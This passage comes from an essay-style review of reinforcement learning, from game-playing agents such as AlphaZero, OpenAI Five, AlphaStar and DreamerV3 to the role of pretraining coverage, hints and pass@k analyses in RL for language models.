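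The network's opponent improved along with it, so nobody had to prepare a series of harder tasks. The robot in the corridor and a scientist looking for a drug have no such opponent.

Self-play also requires a great deal of experience. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 40 years would play about 146,000, so AlphaZero's 44 million games amount to about 300 such lifetimes. For Go, the 2017 paper gives 21 million games and 34 hours of training. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the final version gives 140 million games and 13 days. The figures for chess and shogi stayed the same. The Go training could finish in 13 days only because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel.

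Even so, AlphaZero is a reasonable example of reward maximisation. Its designers gave it no human games, and for Go this seems to have been an advantage. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert players. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

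The method was also general, within limits. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games, changing only the amount of exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. But they trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. DeepMind conceded in its announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly.

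### Atari and Dota without a search

DQN learned to choose joystick actions from the screen and the score, without a search or an opponent. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained it separately on 49 Atari games, each for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. On 29 of the games, it scored more than 75% of what a professional games tester did after about two hours of practice per game.

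DQN is closer than AlphaZero to the plain trial and error of the learning conjecture, but it relied on frequent feedback from the score. Most Atari games award points every few seconds for things a beginner does by accident, such as hitting a brick or shooting an alien, so the score rewards partial progress. DQN failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions, each with at least 8,000 possible actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five with PPO, the same algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues tested on small games, and used no recordings of human play (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against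 the public, although players abandoned many of these before the end.

Random exploration was enough here partly because the agent didn't have to wait until the end of the game for a reward. For example, the developers rewarded it for collecting resources and penalised it when its heroes died. They chose these rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota, and report that the extra signals were "important for successful training". They also subtracted each team's reward from the other's. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could both have done well by leaving each other alone and gathering gold.

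The developers also simplified the task. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities, and the agent could play with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Berner and colleagues think the agent could eventually have done better without the scripts, but they had not tried removing them before it beat the champions.

Learning what remained still took about 45,000 years of Dota by OpenAI's estimate, at 250 years per day. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years gets a little over three years of play, so OpenAI Five needed more than 10,000 times as much. Training lasted ten months, and Dota's publisher kept changing the game. About every two weeks, the developers had to transfer what the agent had learned into a modified network, because starting again each time would have been too expensive.

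### AlphaStar without people

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time, seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains why this makes exploration hard. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. To discover that aircraft are better, it has to construct the right buildings in the right order, produce aircraft and then use them well, over thousands of steps. Each incomplete attempt makes it more likely to lose, so ordinary trial and error teaches it to avoid aircraft.

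The researchers used human play in three ways to get around this. They first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded games. During RL, they penalised it whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the agent trained by imitation. In some games, they also picked a strategy from a human recording, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and rewarded AlphaStar for following it.

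They then removed these aids in a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races. A bot that never does anything has a rating of 0:

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| StarCraft's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Imitation of human players only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
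| The same, with rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data learned from the same wins and losses as the best agent in the table, but it was far worse than the weakest bot supplied with the game. Its rating of 149 implies an expected score of only about 70% against an opponent that never acts.

Starting from an agent trained by imitation, RL alone added only 84 points, and the penalty added another 380. This suggests that an agent soon forgets most of the strategies it has copied unless something makes it keep using them, and that it then cannot find out which ones are worth improving. AlphaStar's full training lasted 44 days and took it above 99.8% of ranked human players. This experiment was much shorter, so an agent without human data might have improved with more time.

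Even self-play needed changes. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so an agent that practises only against its latest self may keep repeating the cycle without improving. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained by simple self-play had a rating of 1,519 but tended to lose to at least one of its earlier versions. DeepMind therefore set up a league that contained past versions and "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Adding the exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

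### Diamonds from scratch

Minecraft is the best example of learning without people. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a table and a pickaxe, mine stone and then iron, build a furnace and dig deep underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings. It used the same settings for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks.

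DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will happen in the game, then practises inside that model, so it learns much more from each step of real play. It trained for 100 million steps, about 58 days at the game's normal speed. DQN needed close to that amount of play for a single, much simpler Atari game.

It also helped that the agent received a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond, which meant that someone had already divided the problem into steps. The researchers also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent that varies its actions at random rarely holds down a button long enough to break one. With a reward for the diamond alone, the task would be much more like the silent lock, because the agent would get no reward until it found a diamond.

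The next version, Dreamer 4, does use human play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains that it learns its world model from recordings, imitates the players, and then improves by RL inside the model. It needs the recordings because, unlike the previous version, it was meant to learn without playing the real game, so it couldn't collect its own examples.

### What animals inherit

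Defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can point to evolution, which produced squirrels, crows and people without programmers, by selecting for reproduction. The number of surviving offspring is a very crude reward, because it is a single total for a whole life, shared by every gene in the animal. Sexual reproduction helps by shuffling genes, so that over many generations a useful gene does well in many different combinations.

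Evolution worked on a scale that no laboratory can match. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) estimated that simulating all the nervous systems evolution had to work with, within one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. A data centre with a million modern AI chips manages perhaps 10²¹, so even the lowest estimate is ten billion times higher. A designer could presumably find a far less wasteful process. But Bostrom also warns against assuming that evolution was bound to produce intelligence. Intelligent observers will always find that it did so on their own planet, even if it fails on nearly all others. Octopuses and crows offer some reassurance, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours.

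Animals also inherit the results of evolution. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A spider can hunt soon after it hatches and a foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves almost no time for trial and error. On this view, the learning an animal does in its lifetime is a short final stage after evolution's very long search.

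The genome is far too small to list each of a brain's connections, so Zador concludes that it must specify rules for growing a brain. He thinks this "genomic bottleneck" may be useful, because rules simple enough to fit in the genome are more likely to work in situations that no ancestor met.

People bring a lot of knowledge even to a game they have never seen. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered the graphics of a simple video game to hide one kind of familiar cue at a time, without changing the rules or the goal. For example, players can guess that a ladder is for climbing, but not if it is drawn as a plain coloured square. Removing some of these cues raised the time people needed from 2 minutes to over 20. The players' most important assumptions were very general, such as that objects matter and that things which look alike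 behave alike.

DQN started without any of these assumptions, so comparing its 38 days with a tester's two hours is a poor way to judge which learns better from reward. But the study can't show where the assumptions came from. Adults have had decades to learn what ladders are for, so evolution can account for only some of the 18 extra minutes.

### A songbird's two rewards

Animals also inherit their rewards. Byrnes's songbird example shows why a single reward might not be enough. A young bird remembers an adult's song and practises until its own song matches. One signal in its brain tracks how close each sound came to the memory, and trains the circuits that control the voice. Another reflects conditions such as hunger and danger, and trains the circuits that control whether the bird sings at all.

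If a hawk appeared after the bird sang a phrase perfectly, a single reward would make the bird less likely to sing the phrase correctly, much as the spider made Ned less likely to open his eyes. With two rewards, each circuit learns only from what it can affect, so part of the credit assignment is built into the bird's wiring before it ever sings. Similarly, the developers of OpenAI Five knew that gold usually helps a team win, and spared the agent from having to learn this.

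One reply is that a single process, natural selection, built the bird's two signals, the foal's legs and whatever children know about objects, while selecting only for reproduction. I think this is correct, and it is a fair answer to anyone who says that a simple measure of success could never lead to intelligence. But it makes the hypothesis about learning much less useful to an engineer. If the reward that was enough is the one evolution maximised, then maximising it took evolution's populations and hundreds of millions of years. Nothing in the history of life suggests that a newborn with a reward signal and no inherited structure would get very far. A designer who can't repeat evolution has to supply a substitute for what it passed on.

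A small version of that longer process can work in a computer. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used a program to search for a learning rule by measuring how well many agents learned with it. The rule it found did better than hand-designed ones on Atari games, and also did well on games that weren't used in the search. Later agents can use the rule without repeating the search.

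### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton, two of the four people who wrote "Reward is enough", now run companies based on learning from experience. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives their reasons. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but not better than people, and that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data. An agent's own experience, by contrast, grows as the agent improves. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or a patient's heart rate, instead of from a person's opinion of what the agent proposes to do.

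"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, as its main example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million of its own. The human proofs were a small share of the total, but they probably mattered a good deal, as recordings of human games did for AlphaStar. AlphaProof also works with a proof checker that never makes a mistake, so it has exact rules, like AlphaZero.

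Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six people the company recruited in September, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked on AlphaStar. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has also arranged to use Nvidia's latest chips through Google Cloud.

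Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview, *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already shown the potential of learning from simulated experience, and that he was disappointed to see the field spend the next eight years on human data. He wants a trillion-parameter model that learns and plans in real time on about 20 watts. Constantin (2026) also gives this as the company's goal in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

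But Sutton doesn't expect AlphaZero's methods to be enough. He and Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be approximate and need constant correction. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, most of the problems people care about will lack the exact rules that let AlphaZero search so well.

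Sutton's proposed design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), is meant to address the search problem directly. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes how it would work. The agent learns a skill for bringing about each important feature of its situation. It then learns what each skill leads to, so that it can plan in large steps instead of single actions. The agent sets these smaller problems for itself, whereas people chose the milestones for DreamerV3. Sutton compares this to a baby that plays with a toy until it has nothing more to learn from it and then moves on. An agent rewarded for such progress should also stop watching a television that shows random noise, because its predictions of the noise never improve.

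Neither company appears to have published results from an agent of this kind. The closest thing is earlier work on a problem that any lifelong learner will face. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained on thousands of tasks in a row gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least-used units to random values, and networks trained this way went on learning. Sutton says the ideas behind it can also cure catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new erases something old. The 2024 experiments don't establish that, since a network may stay able to learn new tasks and still forget old ones.

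Getting enough experience is a harder problem. OpenAI Five could play 250 years of Dota in a day because the game was a program that ran on thousands of machines at once. It played 45,000 years in total, which a thousand robots learning in the real world would take 45 years to match. Sutton is helping to set up a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, with machines sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error, but they will still have to learn from far less experience than OpenAI Five had. He said in July that OaK can't be built yet, and that artificial general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

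## Does pretraining solve the search problem?

A robot in Sutton's kindergarten has to discover most of its useful behaviour for itself. A language model starts RL in a much better position, because its pretraining text is full of problems that people have already solved.

The silent lock with a 20-press code shows how much pretraining can help. An agent that presses the four buttons at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. An agent that has studied the codes people choose for such locks might have a 50% chance of pressing the right button each time, instead of 25%, and would then succeed about once in a million episodes. At 80% per press, it would succeed about once in 87. The agent has this advantage before it earns any reward, and the lock gives no more feedback than before.

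Pretraining similarly makes written solutions easier to find. A model that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 100-token proof about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. A pretrained model that gave each token of the proof a probability of 95% would write it about once in 170 attempts, and other wordings of the same proof would also count. RL then selects among plausible attempts instead of searching through random strings.

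### Sixteen attempts at a problem

If a model's pass rate on a problem is p and it makes G attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, point out. For a group of 16 attempts, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

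GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because every advantage is then 0. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems where this keeps happening the "dead zone". At a pass rate of one in a million, a model would need about a million attempts, or 62,500 groups of 16, to get one success. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 10 billion tokens.

The dead zone is large in practice. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) collected 595 problems from a standard mathematics set that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. The model's pass rate on these problems may not be zero, since a model that passes 1% of the time fails 64 times in a row about half the time. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. This is consistent with such problems holding training back, but it is weak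 evidence, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever made it worse.

### How well does the base model cover good answers?

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how the cost of RL depends on the model it starts from. They consider training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They also assume that d numbers, called features, describe each answer y to a question x, and that training changes only a list of weights θ, one for each feature. The probability of an answer is then

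π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the base model and φ(x, y) is the list of features. This is the linear-softmax assumption. If the reward is itself a weighted sum of the features, the best policy π* has this form, with the reward's weights as θ.

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all questions and answers, of the best policy's probability to the base model's:

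C = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. If the base model gives the right answer with probability 0.001 and β is 0.1, the best policy gives it with probability 0.957, so C is 957. Someone would have to draw roughly that many answers from the base model to see a good one. If the base model's probability is one in a million and β is 0.05, C is about 998,000. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, C can't exceed e^(1/β), because a strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the base model.

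Foster and colleagues measure computation by the number of answers an algorithm draws from the model. They proved that in the worst case, with enough features, an algorithm has to draw a number at least in proportion to

min{C, e^(1/(2β))}

unless it asks for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers. The proof uses a question with one hidden answer that earns a high reward. An algorithm can draw from the base model until it gets that answer, which takes about C samples. Or it can guess weights that would make the answer likely, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with d.

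The number of rewards needed can stay small even when coverage is poor. An earlier algorithm, XPO, needs only about d²/ε² of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. Suppose, for example, that a proof's reward is a weighted sum of ten features. The rewards of ten sufficiently different proofs are then enough to solve for the weights. The algorithm can now recognise an excellent proof, but it still has to get the model to write one. Good coverage therefore reduces the computation needed rather than the number of rewards. Solving for weights wouldn't help with the silent lock, because no short list of features predicts which codes will open it.

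### Choosing which answers to grade

XPO's drawback is that nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and also keeps computation close to the minimum. It works as follows:

1. Take a question, draw two answers from the base model and compare their features.
2. If the pairs kept so far already cover this kind of difference, discard the new pair. Otherwise, get the rewards for both answers and keep the pair.
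3. Repeat these steps many times. The kept pairs form the "spanner", a small collection that covers most of the differences a good policy would produce.
4. Find the weights θ that best predict the differences in reward between paired answers.
5. Take a new question and draw one answer from the base model. To choose a second, keep drawing from the base model and accept each answer with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. If the spanner doesn't cover the difference between the two answers, treat the estimate as 0.
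6. Get the rewards for both answers, add them to the data and go back to step 4.

After enough rounds, the algorithm returns one of the policies from step 5, chosen at random. The number of rewards it queries grows in proportion to d² and doesn't depend on C, while the number of samples it draws grows in proportion to C. In the first three steps, for example, the algorithm could draw a million pairs and query the rewards of only a few.

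The finished policy takes a lot of compute to run, because each answer still requires up to about C samples from the base model. SpannerSampling makes good answers easy to recognise but doesn't make the model write them more often. To get a model that answers correctly the first time, a developer would have to train it on the accepted answers.

Researchers more often try to improve exploration by changing the training objective, for example with a bonus for unusual answers, as in XPO. Foster and colleagues proved that this can't be enough if certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. An algorithm that tests only answers drawn from linear-softmax policies can't always keep both the number of rewards and the running time manageable, whatever objective it uses to choose the policies. This holds even if the running time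 is allowed to grow with e^(1/β) and hence with C. In the environment they construct, nearly every choice of weights produces a model that gives a useless blank answer, and finding an exception amounts to solving one of these puzzles. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle by drawing answers from the base model and filtering them.

### Do these results apply to real models?

The linear-softmax formula can describe a neural network in which only the last layer changes. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that large models behave roughly as if their features were fixed during further training. But RL usually changes every layer, and the reward for a mathematical solution may not be a weighted sum of a manageable number of features. They call extending the algorithm to such models "perhaps the most important question left by our work".

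The lower bound extends to neural networks more easily than the algorithm does, because a method that works for all neural networks must also work for the simple ones. But the bound is for a worst case, with one hidden answer and no clues. In real training, success on one problem often raises the pass rate on similar ones, so a model may solve a hard problem long before it has drawn C samples for it.

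Coverage can also be far better for single steps than for whole answers. If the agent gives each right button on the lock a probability of 50%, the best policy is twice as likely to make each right press, but 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to enter the complete code. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that restarts from partial answers, as VinePPO does, and the computation it needs depends on the ratio for single steps. It requires the stronger assumption that the best policy follows the linear-softmax formula at every token. This assumption can't hold for the silent lock with a short list of features, because the reward gives no information about any single press until all 20 are right.

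### Where does coverage come from?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, not to solve problems, so it isn't obvious why it should provide coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain this with a measure that looks at how often the model seriously underestimates an answer. Let π_D be the distribution that the training text comes from and π̂ the trained model. For answers drawn from π_D, they define

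Cov_N = P[π_D(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

"The Coverage Principle" defines a pretrained model's coverage profile as the share of answers from the source of its training text to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the source does. The paper proves that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. For RL methods such as GRPO, the paper says only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

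Pretraining is usually measured by the average error in predicting text, which can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose one in a million of the source's answers is of a rare kind that the training text happens to leave out. A model that gives this kind of answer a probability of 0 has an infinite average error, yet it covers everything else. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves the average error, and without the penalty for long answers that affects the average error. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, coverage sometimes got worse while the average error kept falling, so the best text predictor isn't always the best starting point for RL.

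The theory assumes that the source of the pretraining text already contains good answers to the task. If 10% of the source's answers are correct, a model that covers the source well also covers correct answers. The theory does not guarantee this if none of the source's answers are correct.

### A line from a film

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage directly. They used RL to train several models to produce one film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. They also trained a second version of each model, which had first imitated the quotation. The last row of the table shows one of these versions.

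| Model | Produced the quotation before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation | 42.8% | 100% |

The two rows for Qwen3-8B are the clearest evidence, because the same model went from learning nothing to learning perfectly once it had some coverage. The other models differ in size and training as well as coverage.

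Clay and colleagues also trained a model on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. When only the right answer was rewarded, the pass rate rose to just 10.2%, although Qwen2-7B had learned the quotation almost perfectly from a slightly lower starting point. So the initial pass rate doesn't determine the outcome by itself. When another language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five milestones in the solution, the pass rate rose to 92.2%. Partial credit can make up for poor coverage, much as a click after each correct press makes the lock easy, but whoever chose the milestones had to know the solution.

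### A room full of good slot machines

GRPO samples answers and makes the successful ones more likely, but it doesn't deliberately explore. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) studied when such reweighting is enough, modelling the problem as a choice among slot machines with unknown odds. Their policy plays each machine with a probability proportional to exp(η × average payout so far), where η increases over time, so it gradually settles on the machines with the highest averages. Unlike UCB, it gives no bonus to machines it has rarely tried.

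This can work badly when there are few machines. Suppose machine A pays 90% of the time and machine B 50%, but A happens to fail on its first play while B pays. If η rises quickly, the policy may almost never try A again, and its total loss then grows in proportion to the number of plays.

With many machines, the policy does well if enough of them are good. Overman and Bayati assume that the chance that a machine's success rate is within ε of 100% is roughly proportional to ε. The expected regret with m machines and T plays is then at most about m + T/m, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 machines and 10,000 plays, this comes to 200, or 2% of the plays. When the policy doesn't play the machine with the best average, it usually plays another good one, so it loses little reward.

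A base model that has a reasonable chance of answering correctly is like a room full of good slot machines, which may explain why GRPO succeeds without a bonus for uncertainty. Overman and Bayati call this only a "structural analogy" because their theorem covers repeated choices among fixed machines, not a network that writes answers to many different questions.

### More practice before RL

One way to raise a model's pass rate before RL is mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks to come. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested it in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With the same total computation, mid-training on problems with 11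 to 14 operations followed by RL scored 10.8% higher than RL alone on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

A little exposure to a subject in pretraining can be enough for RL to build on. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the problems, for example from a zoo to a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. When examples from the new setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL couldn't transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two operations. The training set had 10 billion tokens, so 1% was still about 100 million tokens.

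In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that models that could reliably do every step of a task could still fail to improve through RL if they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this, and RL then produced large gains. Qu suggests testing before RL whether a model can do the steps and whether it can combine them. If it can't do the steps, it needs more training data. If it can do them but can't combine them, it needs examples of combinations or partial rewards.

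Another approach is a curriculum, which adjusts the difficulty of the problems as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves within several attempts, and retesting regularly to find new ones. This worked well on their arithmetic problems, where hard problems used the same operations as easy ones. *POPE* (2026) found less benefit on real mathematics. When a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the strategies it learned on the easy ones didn't help it learn the hard ones. Rewarding the model for more varied choices of tokens made its writing much more random, but it solved hardly any more of the hard problems than with ordinary RL.

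### Hints

If every attempt at a problem fails, a developer can give the model part of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does this by starting the model partway through a reference solution and adjusting the starting point until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. On the silent lock, a trainer could enter the first 19 presses and leave the agent to find the last one. Once the agent had found it, the trainer would enter only 18, and so on. The agent would need at most four tries at each stage and at most 80 episodes in total, the same as if the lock clicked.

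In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes hints only when every attempt in a group has failed. It sees the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution. Training rewards it for hints that lead to some successes and whose lessons carry over to the question without the hint. The second condition matters because a model that succeeds only with a hint hasn't learned to solve the problem. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives hints only during training.

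Lu and colleagues instead give the model reports on its mistakes. When all of its attempts at a problem fail, a larger model compares them with a reference solution and describes the errors. The smaller model tries again with this report, then trains on any correct new answer as if it had written the answer unaided. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way performed about as well as one with 32 billion on 11 tests of reasoning and image understanding. But the 32-billion-parameter model had supplied both the reference solutions and the reports, so the smaller model was partly learning from a model that could already solve the problems.

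### Nudging a model off its usual path

Guided sampling is meant to work without a known solution. If a model gives a good answer with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to find one, and most of the other attempts repeat the model's usual approach. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a short suggestion, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to some of the attempts. A cheap language model writes the suggestions without solving the problem, and nobody checks them. If a suggestion raised the probability of a good answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the average number of attempts needed would fall from 1,000 to 50.

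This method reached an average pass rate of 48.9% on five mathematics tests with 8 attempts per problem. GRPO reached 48.7% with 32 attempts and 2.9 times as much computation. With 64 attempts, GRPO fell to 45.1%, so more sampling doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues also found that suggestions chosen at random worked better than those ranked as most useful, which suggests their main benefit was variety.

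Two methods from October 2026 guide the model less visibly. In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that encourages words such as "However" or "Wait" at the end of a sentence when the model is uncertain how to continue. Their average scores were 1.1 to 2.8 points above the best competing method. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activity during correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, then push later attempts in the directions that separated the two. Without any extra attempts, this raised the average score on six mathematics tests over GRPO by 4.87 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 1.87 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the method learns its directions only from problems the model sometimes solves, so it can't start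 on a set of problems where every attempt fails.

### Has the gap closed or moved?

On this evidence, pretraining seems to close the gap between rewarding success and finding a way to achieve it for many tasks that people have written about at length. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started RL with a score of 15.6% on the AIME. On a problem with that pass rate, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success, so a simple algorithm with a plain reward has plenty of successes to reinforce.

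The other reading is that pretraining moves the gap to tasks that human data doesn't cover. The theory supports this reading, because next-token prediction passes on whatever coverage the text has but can't be relied on to add more. People found the good answers in that text through their own search, which in mathematics took centuries, and mostly wrote down what had worked. A language model inherits the results of that search. When coverage is poor, most of the stronger remedies also depend on a person or another model having already solved the problem.

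But a task can be covered even if nobody has ever completed it. Suppose a new proof needs 50 steps, each of a familiar kind. A model that takes the right step half the time will write the whole proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which is too rare for RL to learn from. At 90% per step, it will succeed about once in 190 attempts, which is often enough for RL to reinforce. A better base model can therefore allow RL to solve a problem whose solution appears in no text.

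A single necessary step that resembles nothing in the pretraining data can still make the whole solution almost impossible to sample. A kitchen robot's language model may have been trained on thousands of recipes that include cracking an egg, but none of them contains the motor commands for it.

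## Can reinforcement learning find strategies that its starting model lacked?

If a model fails a problem before RL and solves it afterwards, it may have learned a new strategy. Or it may already have had the strategy but used it rarely, say on one attempt in fifty, until RL made it the usual choice. The pass rate rises in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers give the original model many more attempts and see whether it solves the problem too.

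### Many attempts instead of one

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a pass rate of p. Since p is unknown, researchers usually draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c that succeed. They estimate pass@k as the share of sets of k attempts, chosen from the n, that include a success. This is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average the estimates over all the problems in a test.

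Suppose a test has two problems, and RL changes a model's pass rates as follows:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL nearly triples the average pass@1, but the base model has the higher average pass@k from k = 7 onwards. The RL model has become more reliable on a problem the base model could already solve, and can no longer solve the other, problem B. If RL had instead raised the success rate on problem B from 0% to 2%, the RL model would lead at every k. Researchers look for that pattern as a sign of new ability.

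The test works only for moderate values of k, the number of attempts. An agent that presses buttons at random has a 63% chance of opening the silent lock within 1.1 trillion attempts, but it doesn't know the code. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. RL expands capability if the trained model solves a problem outside the base model's boundary, and only improves efficiency if it solves a problem inside the boundary more often. The distinction is useful, but a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer. In practice, "could not solve" must mean "did not solve in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts".

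### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem. When the models had tens or hundreds of attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of difficult quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but lowered it with 256.

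More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. The same was true of 23 out of 25 for the RL model. The curves also crossed in programming, where lucky guesses are even less likely to be the explanation because a solution must pass every test.

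On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model solved. Yue and colleagues also checked, for only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the RL model's answers. Those answers resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write.

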